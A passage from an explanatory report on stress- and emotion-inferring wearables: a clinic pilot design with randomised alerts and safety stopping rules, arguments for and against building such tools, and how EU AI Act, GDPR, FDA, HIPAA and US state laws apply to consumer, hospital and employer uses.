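| Weeks 7–8 | Turns alerts off; asks how patients manage without them | No further use if alerts didn't lower distress |
| Withdrawal | Deletes data the patient doesn't want kept; therapist discusses what, if anything, she learned | Later software updates require a new check |

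The silent fortnight would yield about 40 answers per patient at 72% completion. By the earlier calculation for the Dutch students, that is too few to tell whether the readings from one person's watch track her feelings. At this point the clinic can only judge the readings across the group, so some patients will go on to receive alerts that don't suit them, and therapists should tell patients this.

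In weeks 3 to 6, the software decides at random whether to send an alert each time it detects a high reading. Half an hour later, the phone asks about distress, whether or not an alert was sent. Comparing the answers shows whether alerts help, which Schwerdtfeger and colleagues' trials couldn't show. If every patient has three high readings a day, 20 patients will produce 1,680 readings over four weeks and, at 72% completion, about 1,210 answers. If distress varies within patients about as much as stress did in the Dutch students, the pilot would usually detect an average effect of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. A smaller effect would hardly be worth three interruptions a day. A few random prompts should continue throughout, to pick up distress the watch misses.

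The clinic should ask every patient each week whether the alerts have made things worse, since some patients who feel worse won't complain unless asked. Before the pilot starts, the clinic can calculate how often the rule of three in 20 would lead to a pause. If alerts upset 5% of patients, there's about an 8% chance that three or more of the 20 will say so and the clinic will pause a fairly harmless pilot. If they upset 22%, the share of respondents in Kivelä and colleagues' study who said the questions worsened their mood, the chance of a pause is about 85%. A limit of two would catch more harm but would also pause a fairly harmless pilot about a quarter of the time.

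Serious events need stricter rules. If a patient has a panic attack after an alert, the clinic should turn off her alerts that day and review other patients' alerts. If a patient reports suicidal thoughts, a named clinician should phone her the same day. Patients also need to know that nobody monitors the readings at night, because someone who believes the watch will get help may not call for it.

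The teacher decides what her therapist sees. If a summary she shares differs from her own account, the therapist asks her about it and acts on what she says.

Randomly withholding alerts can seem unfair to patients who want every one. The case for doing so is that little is known about whether alerts help, and it would weaken if a good trial showed a benefit. The plan also accepts patients with any anxiety diagnosis, including those with panic disorder, who may react worst. A cautious clinic would enrol patients with panic disorder last, after the first patients had finished without problems.

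### When not to build

A good safety plan can make a tool look acceptable even when its purpose is doubtful. *From Regulation to Support* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of technology meant to change people's emotions in care settings. Most of the tools aimed to reduce negative feelings and increase positive ones. The review draws on critics who object to this aim because they think it treats reasonable feelings as faults to correct, for example by telling a sad person to cheer up. Sadness can help someone grieve, and frustration may push a patient to ask for better care.

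Liu and colleagues propose "emotion support", which would help people express and make sense of feelings without trying to remove them. A watch designed this way might let the teacher mark a hard moment and raise it in therapy, with no breathing exercise. A trial would also need to test whether patients do better with it.

Mohammad says machines can never infer a person's true emotional state, but he thinks they can infer some small part of it well enough to be useful, much as a translation program can help without understanding the text. Whether a rough guess is good enough depends on its purpose. It may be good enough to prompt a question from a therapist, but not to send police to someone's door, which one of the patent applications proposed.

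People who see an unmet need reply that refusing to build these tools also does harm. *An Ethics Checklist for Digital Health Research in Psychiatry* (2022) begins with psychiatry's long-standing need for a better and more scalable way to follow changes in behaviour. Patients wait months for therapy, and a clinician who sees someone for an hour a fortnight may miss a decline. Kunas, Jung and colleagues (2026) note in *Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management* that few stress apps yet use wearables to tailor support to the moment, so some useful designs may be untried.

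The shortage of therapists is a better reason to run careful trials than to sell products, because it doesn't make a stress alert more accurate. It is weakest as a justification for uses in which a reading triggers action against the person's wishes. A patient whose insurer or employer requires her to wear a watch can't take it off when she finds it unhelpful, as a voluntary user can, and improving the alert threshold wouldn't give her that choice.

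## Legal rules and their gaps

An employer in the European Union would usually be breaking the law by making staff wear a watch that infers their emotions. No federal law in the United States specifically forbids this. In both places, the rules depend mainly on which signal the software uses, who uses the software and what its maker says it is for. The accuracy of the readings matters much less, and hardly at all for many consumer products.

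### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It also binds companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so it can apply to American watchmakers.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. These are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count heartbeats, voice, gait, eye movements and the way a person types as biometric data. Under the guidelines, the definition covers software that infers anger from the rhythm of a person's keystrokes, but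 not from what the person writes.

The Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the mere detection of an obvious expression. Software that counts a newsreader's smiles isn't covered unless it also concludes that the newsreader is happy. A product that reports a "downturned mouth", wording that Hernandez and colleagues prefer to "sad person", might therefore fall outside the Act, provided it doesn't also infer a feeling.

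Whether stress counts as an emotion is less clear. The Act's examples of emotions include anger, shame and excitement but not stress, though the list isn't exhaustive. A smartwatch maker could argue that its stress score describes a bodily state, like fatigue. But the European Commission's examples of banned uses include measuring employees' anxiety from their stress levels. The Commission's treatment of illness is also unclear. Its 2025 guidelines exclude identifying whether someone is sick from emotion recognition, yet treat a system that detects depression at work as prohibited.

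### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions from biometric data at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban exists because workers and students have less power than their employers and schools, so they can't easily refuse. It also protects job applicants and applies to video calls. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

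The European Commission reads the medical exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that the maker has declared that it meets EU requirements. An employer can't use the exception to monitor stress in general or to look for burnout. It could measure stress in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, but couldn't use the readings to judge their performance. Tools that help autistic employees or students can also qualify. Even when the exception applies, the employer has to consider less intrusive alternatives and limit how long and how widely it uses the system.

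These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. One open question is whether the ban covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the definition of emotion recognition mentions them but the ban doesn't. A university might argue that software that analyzes speech for suicidal intent is legal because it infers an intention rather than an emotion.

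### High-risk systems and the new dates

Emotion recognition outside work and education is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Providers will have to manage foreseeable risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify as high-risk a smartwatch that uses heart rate or voice to tell wearers whether they are sad, happy or bored, and suggests how to feel better, even if only the wearer sees the result. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* predicts that this example will cause discussion in the wearables industry. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

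Companies also have 16 more months to prepare for the duties on high-risk emotion recognition. These were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will assess products.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
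| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition in general | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices and certain other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are meant for public authorities. A company could launch a poor stress algorithm in 2027 and keep selling it under this exemption, while a competitor launching a better one in 2028 would have to meet every requirement. Watches get frequent software updates, so how long their algorithms stay exempt will depend on which updates count as significant.

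The same amendment could make audits easier because it lets more developers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A clinic could rely on this provision to check whether a watch misses distress more often in patients on beta-blockers.

Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that they must do so no later than the first exposure. A notice can satisfy this duty without mentioning how often the system is wrong. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that giving notice doesn't make an illegal use legal.

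### Device and data-protection law in the EU

Software counts as a medical device in the EU if its maker intends it to diagnose, monitor or treat a disease, but not if it is intended for lifestyle and well-being. If clinicians will use its output to make treatment decisions, an outside body generally has to assess it before it can carry the CE mark. A medical device that also recognises emotions falls under both device law and the AI Act, but the European Parliament and Council have clarified that its maker should follow the assessment procedure in device law, so it doesn't need a second assessment.

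The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to every kind of personal data, so it covers the diary entries and chat messages that the AI Act's definition leaves out. Organisations need a legal basis to use such data. For health data, they also need explicit consent or another specific ground, such as providing care. A record of bipolar symptoms is clearly health data, but it is less clear whether a stress score from a healthy person's watch counts.

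A system that the AI Act allows can still break the GDPR, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Two years before the Act existed, Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank for analysing callers' emotions.

The GDPR also gives people the right to see their data and have errors corrected. The right to correction is hard to use against an inferred feeling. If a patient disputes a line in her file that reads "probable low mood on nine days of 14", the clinic could answer that the line correctly records the software's estimate.

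### Wellness products and medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), published on 6 January, explains how the agency distinguishes such software from the products it regulates, and states that the agency doesn't intend to check whether low-risk wellness products comply with the rules for devices.

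Whether an app counts as a wellness product usually depends on what its maker claims it does. An app that promises to help users manage stress is a wellness product. An app also qualifies if it tracks sleep, work and exercise and claims that this tracking, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety. An app that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder does not qualify, even if it contains the same breathing exercise as a wellness app.

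Under the 2026 version, wellness products can use optical sensors to estimate heart rate variability and can relate the result to stress or recovery. They can also suggest seeing a professional, as long as they don't name a condition or call the reading abnormal. They lose wellness status if they claim to be as accurate as a medical device or issue alerts that recommend clinical action. McGuireWoods' *FDA Says More Wearable Devices Qualify for General Wellness Exception* calls this a material expansion of what may avoid device regulation. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns that ambiguities may make the policy hard to apply.

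One condition is that values which imitate clinical ones, such as blood pressure, must be validated. A stress score from 0 to 100 has no clinical counterpart, so this condition apparently doesn't apply to it, even though users may find such a score harder to check than a blood pressure reading.

The test for low risk has a similar gap. It covers whether a product pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses hazardous technology such as lasers, but not whether a false reading could frighten someone. In an example about exercise tracking, the FDA accepts that inaccuracy is a risk but doesn't count it against a product that makes no medical claims. The agency also states that a product's wellness status doesn't show that it is safe or effective.

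The FDA has taken more interest in chatbots marketed as treatments for mental illness. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, when the agency had not yet authorised any.

### Illinois and other states

Illinois has gone further than the FDA. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself or produce treatment plans that the therapist hasn't reviewed. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

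Unlike the EU's ban, the Illinois rule isn't limited to biometric data, so it appears to cover software that infers sadness from a client's messages. It applies even if the client consents. But the Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so a psychiatrist may be allowed to use a tool that a psychologist can't.

The Act also exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. So a person in Illinois can get emotion readings from an app on her own, but her psychologist can't use AI to produce them. The law is strictest in professional care, where someone is most likely to question a wrong reading.

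Some ways therapists use AI are hard to classify. The Act allows AI to analyse anonymised data to track a client's progress, provided the therapist reviews the result. Software that graphs a client's own mood ratings detects little about the client's mental state, but it probably does detect that state if it marks one week as "probably depressed".

Other states set different limits. Nevada's 2025 law restricts mental health professionals' use of AI largely to administrative work. Utah's 2025 law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits the sale of users' data. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company infers from other data, which could include a stress estimate.

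State privacy laws matter because HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, generally doesn't cover smartwatch makers or mood apps that people use on their own. It covers health insurers, most care providers and the companies that handle data for them. HIPAA can therefore protect a clinic's copy of a patient's stress scores but not the copy on the app or watch company's server. The Federal Trade Commission can still act when a company breaks its privacy promises, as it did against BetterHelp and Cerebral.

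### A consumer watch's stress score

The teacher from the earlier examples might buy her own watch. In the EU, its maker will have the duties that apply to high-risk AI if the watch infers emotions and is launched, or significantly redesigned, on or after 2 December 2027. A watch that tells her she seems anxious and offers a way to calm down closely resembles the Commission's example. A watch that only reports a faster pulse than usual probably wouldn't trigger these duties.

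It is less clear who has to inform someone who uses a watch to check her own stress. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that a deployer is an organisation or a person acting professionally. She is therefore not a deployer, but the watchmaker might be if it runs the analysis as a service. The watchmaker has GDPR duties either way, because it handles her personal data.

In the US, a smartwatch's emotion score is a wellness feature as long as the company only makes claims about stress management. The FDA won't review it, and HIPAA won't cover it. A therapist who starts using the watch to manage a patient's anxiety disorder will be relying on a product that nobody had to test for that purpose.

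### A hospital's mood-monitoring app

Suppose a hospital gives patients with bipolar disorder an app that analyses their voices and collects daily mood ratings, so that staff can spot a relapse. The app is a medical device in both the EU and the US because its stated purpose is to monitor a disease. HIPAA also applies if the hospital is American. In the EU, if the voice analysis infers mood as an emotion, it is also high-risk emotion recognition, and the hospital, as the deployer, has to tell patients about it.

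Under the GDPR, the hospital may be able to rely on its role as a care provider instead of asking for consent. If so, asking for consent again after two weeks, as suggested earlier, would be good practice but not a legal duty.

The ban on emotion recognition in the workplace doesn't stop clinicians from using it on patients. But a therapist on a video call is at work, so the hospital must make sure the software doesn't analyse the therapist's face or voice too. In Illinois, the hospital's psychologists couldn't let the app infer patients' moods, though its psychiatrists might be allowed to.

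If the hospital dropped the voice analysis and kept the typed ratings, the app would no longer be an emotion recognition system under the AI Act. It would still be a medical device, and the ratings would still be health data. Location and screen-unlock data, which Adler and colleagues used to estimate depression risk, are harder to classify because it isn't clear when a habit counts as a behavioural characteristic under the Act.

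### An employer's stress programme

If the teacher's school gave its staff watches and received a weekly stress report, this would very likely be illegal in the EU, even if the teachers agreed and the school meant well. The European Commission specifically says that assessing employees' well-being does not count as a medical reason.

The legal status of a version that shows the score only to the teacher is less certain. The Commission allows emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if managers don't get the results and it doesn't affect her job. It doesn't make the same exception for stress programmes, so a cautious school would buy its staff a different product.

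The school could instead send a questionnaire about stress, or use software to estimate morale from the text of teachers' emails. Neither uses biometric data, so the ban doesn't apply. The GDPR still applies, and the email software could be high-risk under a separate part of the AI Act if the school used it to evaluate staff. But many teachers would probably find the email software at least as intrusive as the watch.

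An American school would face fewer limits. HIPAA protects the readings if the programme is part of the staff health plan, but generally not if the school runs it directly. Disability law restricts medical examinations by employers, though a wellness score may not count as one. The Illinois Act applies only if the programme offers therapy or involves a licensed therapist.

### What no rule clearly covers

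None of these laws limits how often an app can ask people how they feel. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more data than they need, but a developer can say that it needs many self-reports, which may be true for a personal model. The AI Act's accuracy requirements could increase the burden on users, because better evidence on accuracy requires more self-reports.

No rule specifically deals with measurement reactivity either. A provider of a high-risk system will have to consider foreseeable harm to health, which could include panic after a false alert, but it may not find such harm unless it asks users. American wellness companies have less reason to ask, because the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its injury-reporting rules against low-risk wellness products. A company whose stress alerts trigger panic attacks may therefore never have to report them.

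The rules also leave a gap for devices that secretly give users false feedback. The AI Act bans deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, but only when they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A bracelet that calms its wearer with a false heartbeat might not meet that condition, even though she would object if she knew.

The largest gap may be emotion inferred from text, because chatbots work mainly with text. The European Commission notes that language-based AI companions aren't specifically classed as high-risk, though one that analyses a user's voice for emotion could be. A chatbot that infers despair from a typed message has to disclose that it is AI, but the rules for emotion recognition don't apply to it. Accuracy gives little reason to exempt text, given the errors that Dorn and colleagues found in text models.

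### Tighter rules and access to care

The case for tighter rules is that the current ones rely too heavily on what companies claim. Two watches with the same sensor and the same error rate can have different legal duties because one company's claims mention "anxiety disorder" and the other's mention "stress". Users can't easily test a score themselves, and those most likely to be frightened by a false one may buy a tracker because they are already anxious. A modest rule would leave products on the market but require any company that sells a stress score to publish how well it matches users' own reports and to record complaints of distress.

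The main objection is that rules can block useful care, especially when therapists are scarce. The Illinois ban might stop psychologists from trying something like the Anxiety Meter, which seemed to help autistic children use calming strategies. Compliance is also expensive, and small developers can least afford it. The European Parliament and Council accepted part of this argument when they delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems. They also made it easier to test AI medical devices under supervision before sale.

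In the state professional regulator's announcement (IDFPR, 2025), Kyle Hillman of the Illinois social workers' association said that the Illinois Act strengthens oversight "while allowing for thoughtful innovation". The Act does leave room for innovation in scheduling, record-keeping and some analysis of anonymised data, but its ban on detecting emotions has no exception for research or for tools that have done well in trials.

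Illinois's ban probably deprives patients of little for now, because no trial described here has shown that inferring emotions from sensors improves treatment. Later trials could show a benefit, and the EU's rules at least let a developer bring a therapeutic tool into use by having it assessed as a medical device. Illinois could keep its ban for untested tools and exempt those that have helped patients in a controlled trial, which would also give developers a reason to run one.
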